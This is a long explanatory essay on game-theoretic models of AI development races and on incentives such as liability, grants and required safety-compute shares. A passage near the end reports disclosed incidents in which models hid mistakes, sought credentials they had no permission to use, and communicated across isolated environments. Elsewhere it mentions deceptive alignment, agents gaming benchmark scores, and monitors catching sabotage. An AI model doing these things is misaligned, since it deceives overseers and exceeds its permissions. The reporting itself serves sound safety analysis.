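Pacing creates a smaller overhang than a halt because developers keep training new models. If available computing power doubles every six months but a rule lets developers double what they use only once a year, after two years they will have four times as much as they may use. After a complete two-year halt, they would have sixteen times as much as they used before it. At that rate, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor would let computing power grow to at most about 1.4 times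 its starting level. But if a court or a new government suddenly removed a pacing rule that had lasted for many years, the jump in computing power used could still be large.

Pacing rules that depend on safeguards carry almost the same risk of becoming permanent as a halt does. A regulator who can refuse any model beyond a threshold can keep refusing, as American nuclear regulation shows. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on superintelligence would have the same problem. But developers would still have income and new models below the threshold, so they could more easily challenge a bad standard than an industry that had shut down.

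Pacing in one country needs much less enforcement than a global halt, because a few companies build all the leading models and evaluators can work inside those companies. International pacing could be harder to enforce than a halt, because inspectors can confirm that a data center is idle more easily than they can determine what a busy one is doing. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might check that data centers are idle during a short joint suspension of large training runs.

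## Do competing developers spend enough on safety?

The case for faster development with safety incentives depends on competing developers doing enough safety work. In most game-theoretic models, self-interested firms do too little, for two separate reasons.

Competing developers have two reasons to spend too little on safety. The first is that a firm pays for its own safety work but shares the benefit with others. Suppose three equal companies could reduce the chance of catastrophe with a $2 billion project that preserves $3 billion of the industry's expected profits. The project is worth doing, but each company would get back only $1 billion, so none of them will pay for it alone. The companies also don't count losses to people outside the industry. The second reason is that time and computing power used for safety lower a firm's chance of winning the race.

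### Why a close race is dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this problem in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is how much worse it is to lose than to win.

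Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Cutting safety to win therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

leader's safety = Δ ÷ e

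up to a maximum of 1. If the winner takes everything (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If losing costs only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance falls to 40 percent. Firms with equal capabilities cut safety to zero.

This supports the argument for keeping a lead over less careful rivals, as long as the leader uses the lead to improve safety. It also shows that making defeat less damaging can help as much as a bigger lead. But each firm chooses only once in this model, so none can respond to a rival's restraint.

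In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. In his example, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and stop when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent.

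At racing speed, each extra month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the other companies' losses would alone lead a company to refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the prize must explain why companies refuse delays that would reduce it by more. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is 65 percent if he averages over both orders of removal, and 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

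These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies chose the assumed speed. His model can't show that real companies race for this reason. But it suggests that a company that wanted to come first would still face much of the pressure to race even if it had to pay for the harm it causes.

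### When would two firms slow down voluntarily?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and respond. Each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Their capabilities are the sum of their past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, and could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared.

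There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard that may increase as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms care about no other harm it does. Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate β. (These are not the α and β of the growth model with a single planner.) Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

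Suppose the firms start level at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they may lose everything at any time. If both pace, they advance at speed g, stay at the threshold and face no danger. With a discount rate r, each dollar of current annual profit makes a firm worth

racing: 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))

pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

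λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. Suppose α − β is 0.2 a year. If g is 0.5, pacing cuts profit growth from 20 to 10 percent a year, so both firms prefer pacing only if the hazard from racing is at least 0.10 a year. If g is 0.9, they give up only 2 percentage points of growth, and a hazard of 0.02 a year is enough. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to the firms.

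Preferring to pace together does not guarantee that the firms will do it. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its own behavior alone. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
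- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two limits differ because of how the rival behaves. A leader that slows to g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth if its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows too, the leader regains (1 − g)β because the rival's progress hurts it less. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the limit is 0.25 if the rival races and 0.10 if it slows. At any hazard between these limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed, but each will race if it expects the other to.

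The firms can sustain the better outcome if each makes a believable promise to pace its development for as long as the other does, and to race forever after a breach. This would work where both outcomes are possible, but it may not if the firms are already far above the threshold, because the leader may then lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The racing-only range includes hazards that most people would find intolerable. At a hazard of 0.08 a year, with g = 0.5, the firms still race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 55 percent. Voluntary pacing by firms that count only their own profits is therefore a low standard of safety.

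### Does faster safety progress end the race?

The next table shows what happens if safety research gets faster and the hazard rises by 0.02 a year for each unit of distance above the threshold. The values are illustrative, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.25.

| Safety speed, g | Effective hazard of racing | Pacing possible from | Racing no longer an equilibrium above | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
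|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10% |

Faster safety progress helps even if the firms keep racing, because the gap between them and the threshold grows more slowly. It also makes joint pacing possible, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. But racing is still an equilibrium in both rows.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms can keep racing however close g gets to 1, at least when the hazard rises in proportion to distance. As safety speeds up, the danger of racing and the temptation to race fall at about the same rate. In this example, firms still race at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by 0.025 or less per unit of distance. Safety research alone therefore can't guarantee that firms will stop racing, though it can make the race much less dangerous for a time.

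### Hidden progress

Firms can respond to a rival's speed only if they can see it. In another version of the game, a model becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot immediately undo. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is low, but can last with any delay if the hazard is high enough. At hazard levels in between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short.

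Under the formula for a constant hazard, with the same profit figures and g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.11 a year supports pacing only if models become visible within about five months. At a hazard of 0.15, it supports pacing even if models stay hidden for more than two years. Secrecy could therefore easily undermine an agreement between firms that only slightly prefer pacing.

This is an argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, if those evaluators are allowed to tell rivals how far a company has progressed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same. Long testing before release has a related drawback, because it hides new capabilities from rivals for longer unless somebody reports them.

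### What if firms can speed up safety?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can't affect g, the rate at which the safety threshold rises. No firm can pay to raise the threshold faster, and it keeps rising when both firms pause. Advocates of incentives dispute this assumption because they expect rewards to raise g. Many accelerationists would add that better models will raise it too. Someone who fears that a halt would end safety funding could also object, since g might fall once developers stopped. The game shows how firms would respond to a given rate of safety progress, but not whether a halt or a subsidy would produce the higher rate.

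*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build human-level AI. It assumes that the chance the AI is aligned rises with time at a learning rate neither rival can change. The paper suggests extending the model so that each rival can raise that rate by spending more, with diminishing returns, but leaves the full analysis to later work.

Even in the simpler formulas, pacing gives firms some reason to pay for safety. While firms pace, g limits their speed. With a discount rate of 0.25 and α − β = 0.2, raising g permanently from 0.5 to 0.6 increases a firm's value from 6.7 to 7.7 times its current annual profit. The firm would therefore pay up to about one year's profit for research that achieved this increase. But its rival would gain just as much without paying. Research costing one and a half years' profit would be worthwhile for the two firms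 together, but not for either alone.

Gan's model is less encouraging for advocates of incentives. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent but could still race, the risk would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The common rule on speed, which leaves the safety share at 5 percent, cuts it to 4.1 percent. The comparison depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power companies use for safety, so five times as much makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. If automated researchers made safety work much more productive than that, a larger safety share would reduce the risk more.

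### Would developers spend cheaper safety on more speed?

Even a great success in alignment research might not make AI much safer if developers respond by taking more risks. Suppose a company accepts a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a new method halves the risk at every level of performance. The company can keep the same performance and run a 5 percent risk, or build a more powerful system and go back to 10 percent. Economists call the second response risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they wear seatbelts.

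Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this choice built by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors. Risk compensation, in which developers respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, normally cancels only part of the measure's benefit. In a race it can cancel the whole benefit, because firms also want the extra performance to beat their rivals. Under some assumptions total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

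There is an important exception when firms already build the most powerful system they can afford. They can't respond to better safety methods by increasing performance, so those methods lower the risk. Reckless firms are the most likely to be in this position. Firms that have held back for safety can still speed up, so a small improvement in safety methods may do no good until safety becomes cheap enough for them to reach the limit too. The exception is weaker if the same research also raises the limit on performance, as work on RLHF arguably did.

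The argument applies to halts too. If researchers used a two-year halt to develop better safety methods and all limits were then lifted, competing firms could offset the safety gains by building more dangerous systems. A lasting limit on capability would prevent this.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related question, whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Firms can use it for performance or for safety, and greater performance makes safety harder to achieve. If X is the computing power spent on each, then

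performance ∝ (X for performance)^b

safety ∝ (X for safety)^a ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. The exponent θ measures the conflict between the two goals. If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(a − θb). Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes identical firms less safe when θ is above a/b and safer when θ is below it.

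In their example, a and b are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a firm with safety odds of 9 to 1 doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, and if θ is 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to 1. Much of the disagreement over acceleration is about whether θ for AI is above or below the dividing line. If a model must be safe to be useful, as with a self-driving car, θ may even be negative, and more resources would make the industry safer. If powerful systems become harder to align as they improve, extra resources could make the race more dangerous.

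When a government subsidizes only one firm, a small subsidy often reduces safety because the firm uses some of the money to compete harder. A huge subsidy can bring the chance of disaster close to zero because the other firms can barely compete and the favored firm can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a firm that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors typically helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often does harm. They calculated these results by computer for particular parameter values, so the results are more useful as warnings than as predictions.

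Customers can give AI developers a reason to spend more on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. Competition between those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This counts against the claim that markets never reward safety, and it fits the work companies do to make their products reliable. It is much less reassuring about a catastrophe, because a customer will pay to avoid its own lawsuits and lost data but has little reason to pay to protect everyone else.

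### Does it help to have fewer firms or richer ones?

Game theorists disagree about how the number of competitors affects the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms divide it, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed rather than safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more of them, provided the total danger at a given speed stays the same. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), a coauthor of the Bueno de Mesquita paper, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

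There is less disagreement that firms can rationally continue a race they wish had never started. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the market. Suppose a rival working alone would cause a catastrophe with 40 percent probability, and the catastrophe would cost every firm 10 units. A firm that stays out expects to lose 4 units. If it joins, the risk rises to 45 percent, but if there is no catastrophe, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 2 units. Its expected loss falls to 3.95 units, so it joins, although both firms would be better off if neither raced.

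In a crowded market, giving firms more money or computing power raises the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite when there are few enough firms that each expects to benefit from human-level AI, because extra resources then let each firm do more safety work. The result suggests that incentives are more likely to work when there are few firms. It also makes AI companies' public support for regulation more credible, since a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still race without one.

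Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, or wait so that a rival will test the technology first. Early deployment is more likely when firms use similar technology. Frontier companies mostly do, which suggests that they will not wait for a rival to go first.

### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race. It analyzes 2,888 choices by 338 participants, grouped into 172 pairs.

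In each round, both players in a pair chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. For a player who never chose safely, that risk reached its maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

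Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make participants act more safely and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants behaved about the same when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people copied their opponents. In their fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised a person's odds of choosing unsafely by about 84 percent. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time would then do so about 65 percent of the time.

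The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker. After both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which in the same example raises the probability from 50 to 57 percent. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out participants' first choices. The effect also seems to depend on recent behavior. If a participant had just chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the coefficients imply that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

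The experiment also differs from the AI race in that an unsafe player risked only their own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in the same line of research, also confines the risk to the unsafe player. In a race toward a shared catastrophe, players would bear the consequences of their opponents' choices too, and the experiment can't show whether that danger would make them cooperate. It is still evidence that people respond strongly to what a rival has just done, so visible restraint by one developer may encourage some restraint in another.

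### Could countries stop out of self-interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries do not always prefer racing to pausing, a preference that would make a halt between them look hopeless. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be much larger than 1.

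Racing against a state that pauses improves the chance of winning. How much it improves depends on σ, which represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

In this formula, e is the number from the hazard calculations. If C is higher still, each state will pause even when its rival races. The table gives both levels of C for the cases that Roussel and colleagues illustrate.

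| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Mutual pause stable if C is above | Each state pauses whatever its rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a state would join a mutual pause if it considered a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will race if it distrusts the other. Two firms face the same problem in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's game. A mutual pause is more likely if winning is less decisive or if nobody knows who would win.

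A lead can make a mutual pause harder to reach. If one state leads by 0.2 and the other values match the top row, the leader will join a mutual pause at any cost of catastrophe (C) above zero. The follower will join only if C is above about 3.6, because its best chance of winning is to race while the leader waits. A country that tries to get far ahead before negotiating might therefore become more willing to pause but make its rival less willing.

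Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no state's interest, including the likely winner's. Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, claim only that governments may come to see it that way. They accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but point to expert warnings, new safety institutes and opinion polls as signs that governments' estimates of C are rising. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is weak evidence of how China's leaders would choose. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

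The model also leaves out verification. A state that could not tell whether its rival had paused might race even if C were well above the first level in the table. Even with a pause, one of the two states in the model still builds superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all risk of catastrophe. If researchers used the time poorly and reduced the risk only from 15 to 10 percent, both states would have less reason to pause.

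## Which incentives could pay for alignment research at speed?

Competing developers spend too little on safety because each pays for its own safety work while all of them share the benefit. An incentive can correct this by paying developers to do alignment research or penalizing them for not doing it. Five kinds of incentive have serious advocates.

| Instrument | Who pays | What somebody must measure | Status in December 2026 |
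|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand for reliable models | Customers, through higher prices | Failures that customers can see | Exists |
| Required safety share | Developers, and then their customers | Money or computing power spent on safety | Voluntary promises only |
| Grants, prizes and advance purchases | Taxpayers, donors and some developers | Progress on a project, or a finished method | Small grants and a few prizes |
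| Liability with compulsory insurance | Developers and insurers | Who caused a harm, and how much worse it could have been | Ordinary liability, without compulsory insurance |
| Permission that depends on evidence | Developers | Whether a model is safe enough | Bills in Congress and voluntary audits |

### What customers will pay for

Businesses pay more for models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so developers fund research that produces such models. The UK government calls trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and says that solving alignment would remove it. If so, a company that made real progress on alignment would sell more. Funding for this research would also grow with the industry, and no official would have to decide how to allocate it.

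But customers can reward only what they observe. By a standard rule of statistics, someone who has watched n tasks without a failure can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, or below 0.3 percent after 1,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents in August, and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000. To be confident that a rival's agents did better, a customer would have to watch about 141,000 decisions, be able to recognize any bad one, and see none, and still could not tell whether the model was deceptively aligned.

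Markets therefore reward visible good behavior but barely penalize misalignment that is rare or hidden. Winter and Bullock accept in *Radical Optionality* that companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations and bring on regulation. But they conclude that markets handle the largest risks of AI poorly, because most of the harm would fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

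Job applicants also reward visible behavior, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out that a recruit may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which misleads other companies about how much it matters. He still expects the effects to be good overall. His larger objection is that the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate", so an industry that matched it would still be in danger.

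### A fixed share for safety

A government could require every developer to spend a set fraction of its budget or computing power on safety. The rule would remove the competitive penalty for spending on safety, because rivals would bear the same cost. Developers would pay at first, then pass some of the cost on to customers, as carmakers did under the Clean Air Act.

In the best-known proposal, from October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team that it dissolved in May 2024. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never kept that promise.

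OpenAI's promise was also weaker than the headline figure suggested, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is less than 1 percent of what it has in 2026. A legally required share would have to apply to current computing power, or growth would erode it in the same way.

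Anthropic has published the most recent figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. Outlets also reported a figure of 12 percent, but they disagree about what it measures. Business Today takes it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reads it in much the same way. EconoTimes takes it as the share of all research computing power that went to AI-driven research, in which case it doesn't measure safety work. If the 6 percent figure is right, Anthropic would have to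 increase safety's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

Staff counts also suggest a low share. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the number was too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may be true, but it means the measured share depends heavily on who counts as a safety worker.

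Computing power is easier to count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work for every computing job. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat simple logs, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the computing power, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. Audits could then check whether a company had moved a third of its resources, but could not detect an increase from 6 to 8 percent.

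Even with an accurate log, a rule would still have to define what counts as safety. If the required share included monitoring like OpenAI's, which adds about 20 percent overhead, a company might meet most of the requirement without doing any alignment research. Monitoring is valuable, but it mainly helps catch a misaligned model, so a rule meant to fund alignment research would need to count that research separately from monitoring.

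How much a required share would reduce risk depends partly on where the computing power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chips for safety research come from customers, they get less service but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If the chips come from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives but also keeps the world longer at each level of danger.

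Moving chips from capability research to alignment research delays the finished technology. If customers would gain a great deal from that technology, they would lose less by giving up some service now. If they would gain little, they would lose less from the delay.

The version funded by customers is the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of acceleration with safety incentives, because capability still advances on its original timetable. In Gan's baseline, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If he assumes a 25 percent probability at full speed, it cuts that to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also took chips from capability research. These rules work best when they concentrate safety research early. There is also little downside to adopting them before anyone knows which safety methods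 will work, unless the safety research itself advances capability.

The results depend on assumed figures for how productive safety research is, and Gan limits how much service customers may lose, which keeps the more restrictive rules small. The results support the claim that incentives can greatly reduce risk without delay, but even a large reduction may leave an intolerable risk. A world that began with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe would still have a risk above 50 percent.

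No law requires AI developers to devote a share of their resources to alignment research. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a share as part of a plan for slower development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's own figures as a way for the public to see how developers use their resources.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

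Public grants pay researchers who have no frontier model to sell, so the grants can support work that no company would fund. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with £15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

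UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a fund that had grown to £27 million. That is an average of about £450,000 each if the whole fund goes to these projects. In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is building a system with as little ability to pursue goals as possible, in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and limits on memory could shape the behavior of AI systems.

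The number of applications suggests that money, more than ideas or people, limits research outside the companies. But the fund is not a steady source of it. The announcement of the 60 grants promised another round in the summer, but *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI's website for the project, now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The fund also isn't fully independent of the AI industry. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business are also partners.

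UK AISI pays its grants monthly, after researchers report that they have reached agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers from teams that do nothing, but reaching a milestone does not show whether the research makes a powerful model safer. Researchers who need the next payment also have a reason to choose milestones they are sure to reach, which is a poor fit for a field that may need a new idea.

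A prize pays for a result, whoever achieves it, and costs nothing if everyone fails. The difficulty is describing the result beforehand. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways to get an AI to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better. It paid out $274,000 for promising proposals. None solved the problem, so judges had to decide which failed attempts were most useful. A prize for a benchmark score would be easier to award but also easier to game. In the August experiments by Chen and colleagues, some agents resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, and a large cash prize would tempt people to do the same.

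An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, as long as it meets a published standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation used one to commit $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The money gave manufacturers a reason to expand production for people who could not pay much. The manufacturers knew what they had to make, though, because rich countries were already using a pneumococcal vaccine.

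Buyers could specify few alignment products precisely, but a monitor may be one. A government could promise $500 million for a monitor that catches as many planted acts of sabotage as OpenAI's but uses only 5 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, rather than 20 percent. Independent testers could check both the detection rate and the computing power. Nobody could write an equally clear specification for a method that keeps a superintelligence honest. No government appears to have made such a commitment for alignment research.

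### Damages from a company that cannot pay

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In theory this is the neatest incentive, because officials don't need to know which safety measures work. The company compares the cost of each measure with the damages it expects to avoid, and keeps developing as fast as it safely can.

Liability fails as an incentive when the harm is greater than the company's wealth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds a system that could cause $100 trillion of damage. Even a court that took everything the company had would recover only 1 percent of the loss. If the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 trillion, but the company's expected damages are at most $10 billion. A $20 billion safety project that halved that chance would be worth $500 billion to the world but at most $5 billion to the company, so the company would turn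 it down.

A trillion dollars is a realistic value for a frontier developer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion. The gap may also be worse than the arithmetic suggests, because shareholders in a company that had just caused a catastrophe would probably lose everything with or without a lawsuit. The threat of damages might therefore not make them any more cautious, and there would be no court to award damages if the catastrophe killed everyone.

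The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed several remedies in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. First, courts or legislators would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Second, a company whose AI caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. It would pay these damages before any catastrophe, which could leave the company unable to pay or leave no one to compensate.

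In a simplified version, the punitive award for a near miss would be

award = (chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose the chance of the $100 trillion disaster is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, the award would be $100 billion, which a trillion-dollar company could pay. The company's expected cost would then be $10 billion, equal to the expected loss it imposes on everyone else.

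But if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the award would have to be $10 trillion, and the company would again be insolvent. In general, the company can pay only if near misses are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, because the loss is 100 times the company's value. Weil's method therefore works best for dangers preceded by many warnings. It would do little about a system that hid its misalignment until it could do enormous harm. Weil recognizes that precautions against small accidents may differ from those against large ones, and he would adjust the awards accordingly.

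American courts would also resist. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that condition. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the near miss in the example did $100 million of actual harm, the punitive award would be 1,000 times as large.

Weil's third remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous systems. Companies would pay premiums before any accident, and insurers could charge less to those that do better safety work. American nuclear plants already have such a system. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and the whole industry shares the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what happens beyond that. Because they share this cost, nuclear operators have a reason to care about each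 other's safety that AI developers lack.

However, no insurer could cover a loss of $100 trillion. All the world's insurers collect between $7 trillion and $8 trillion in premiums a year, for every kind of risk. They also set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. A required policy of $50 billion might still be worthwhile because the insurer would want to inspect the company, but its inspectors would concentrate on accidents likely to cost $50 billion or less.

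Criminal law can punish executives even when their company has no money left to pay damages. The bill by Sanders and Casar would punish developers who violate its ban on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison, as Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports. A country that allowed fast development could set the same penalty for lying about safety tests. This might deter an executive more than damages would, though not one who sincerely believed the system was safe.

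Any penalty for near misses gives companies a strong reason to conceal them. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on how one reads the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. In September OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six other incidents from the previous six months. These included models hiding mistakes, seeking credentials they had no permission to use, and communicating between environments that were supposed to be isolated. Outsiders could not have sued over these incidents before the disclosure because they did not know about them.

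As of December 2026, AI companies face ordinary liability, which is getting stricter in Europe. Under a revised EU directive, makers of defective software, including AI, are liable without proof of carelessness for products sold from 9 December. The directive covers people's injuries, property damage and data loss, so it helps most with failures that customers already notice. Neither the EU nor the United States requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe. Companies often ask for immunity in exchange for accepting regulation, but Amodei wants any new American law to leave civil liability in place, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

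### Permission that depends on evidence

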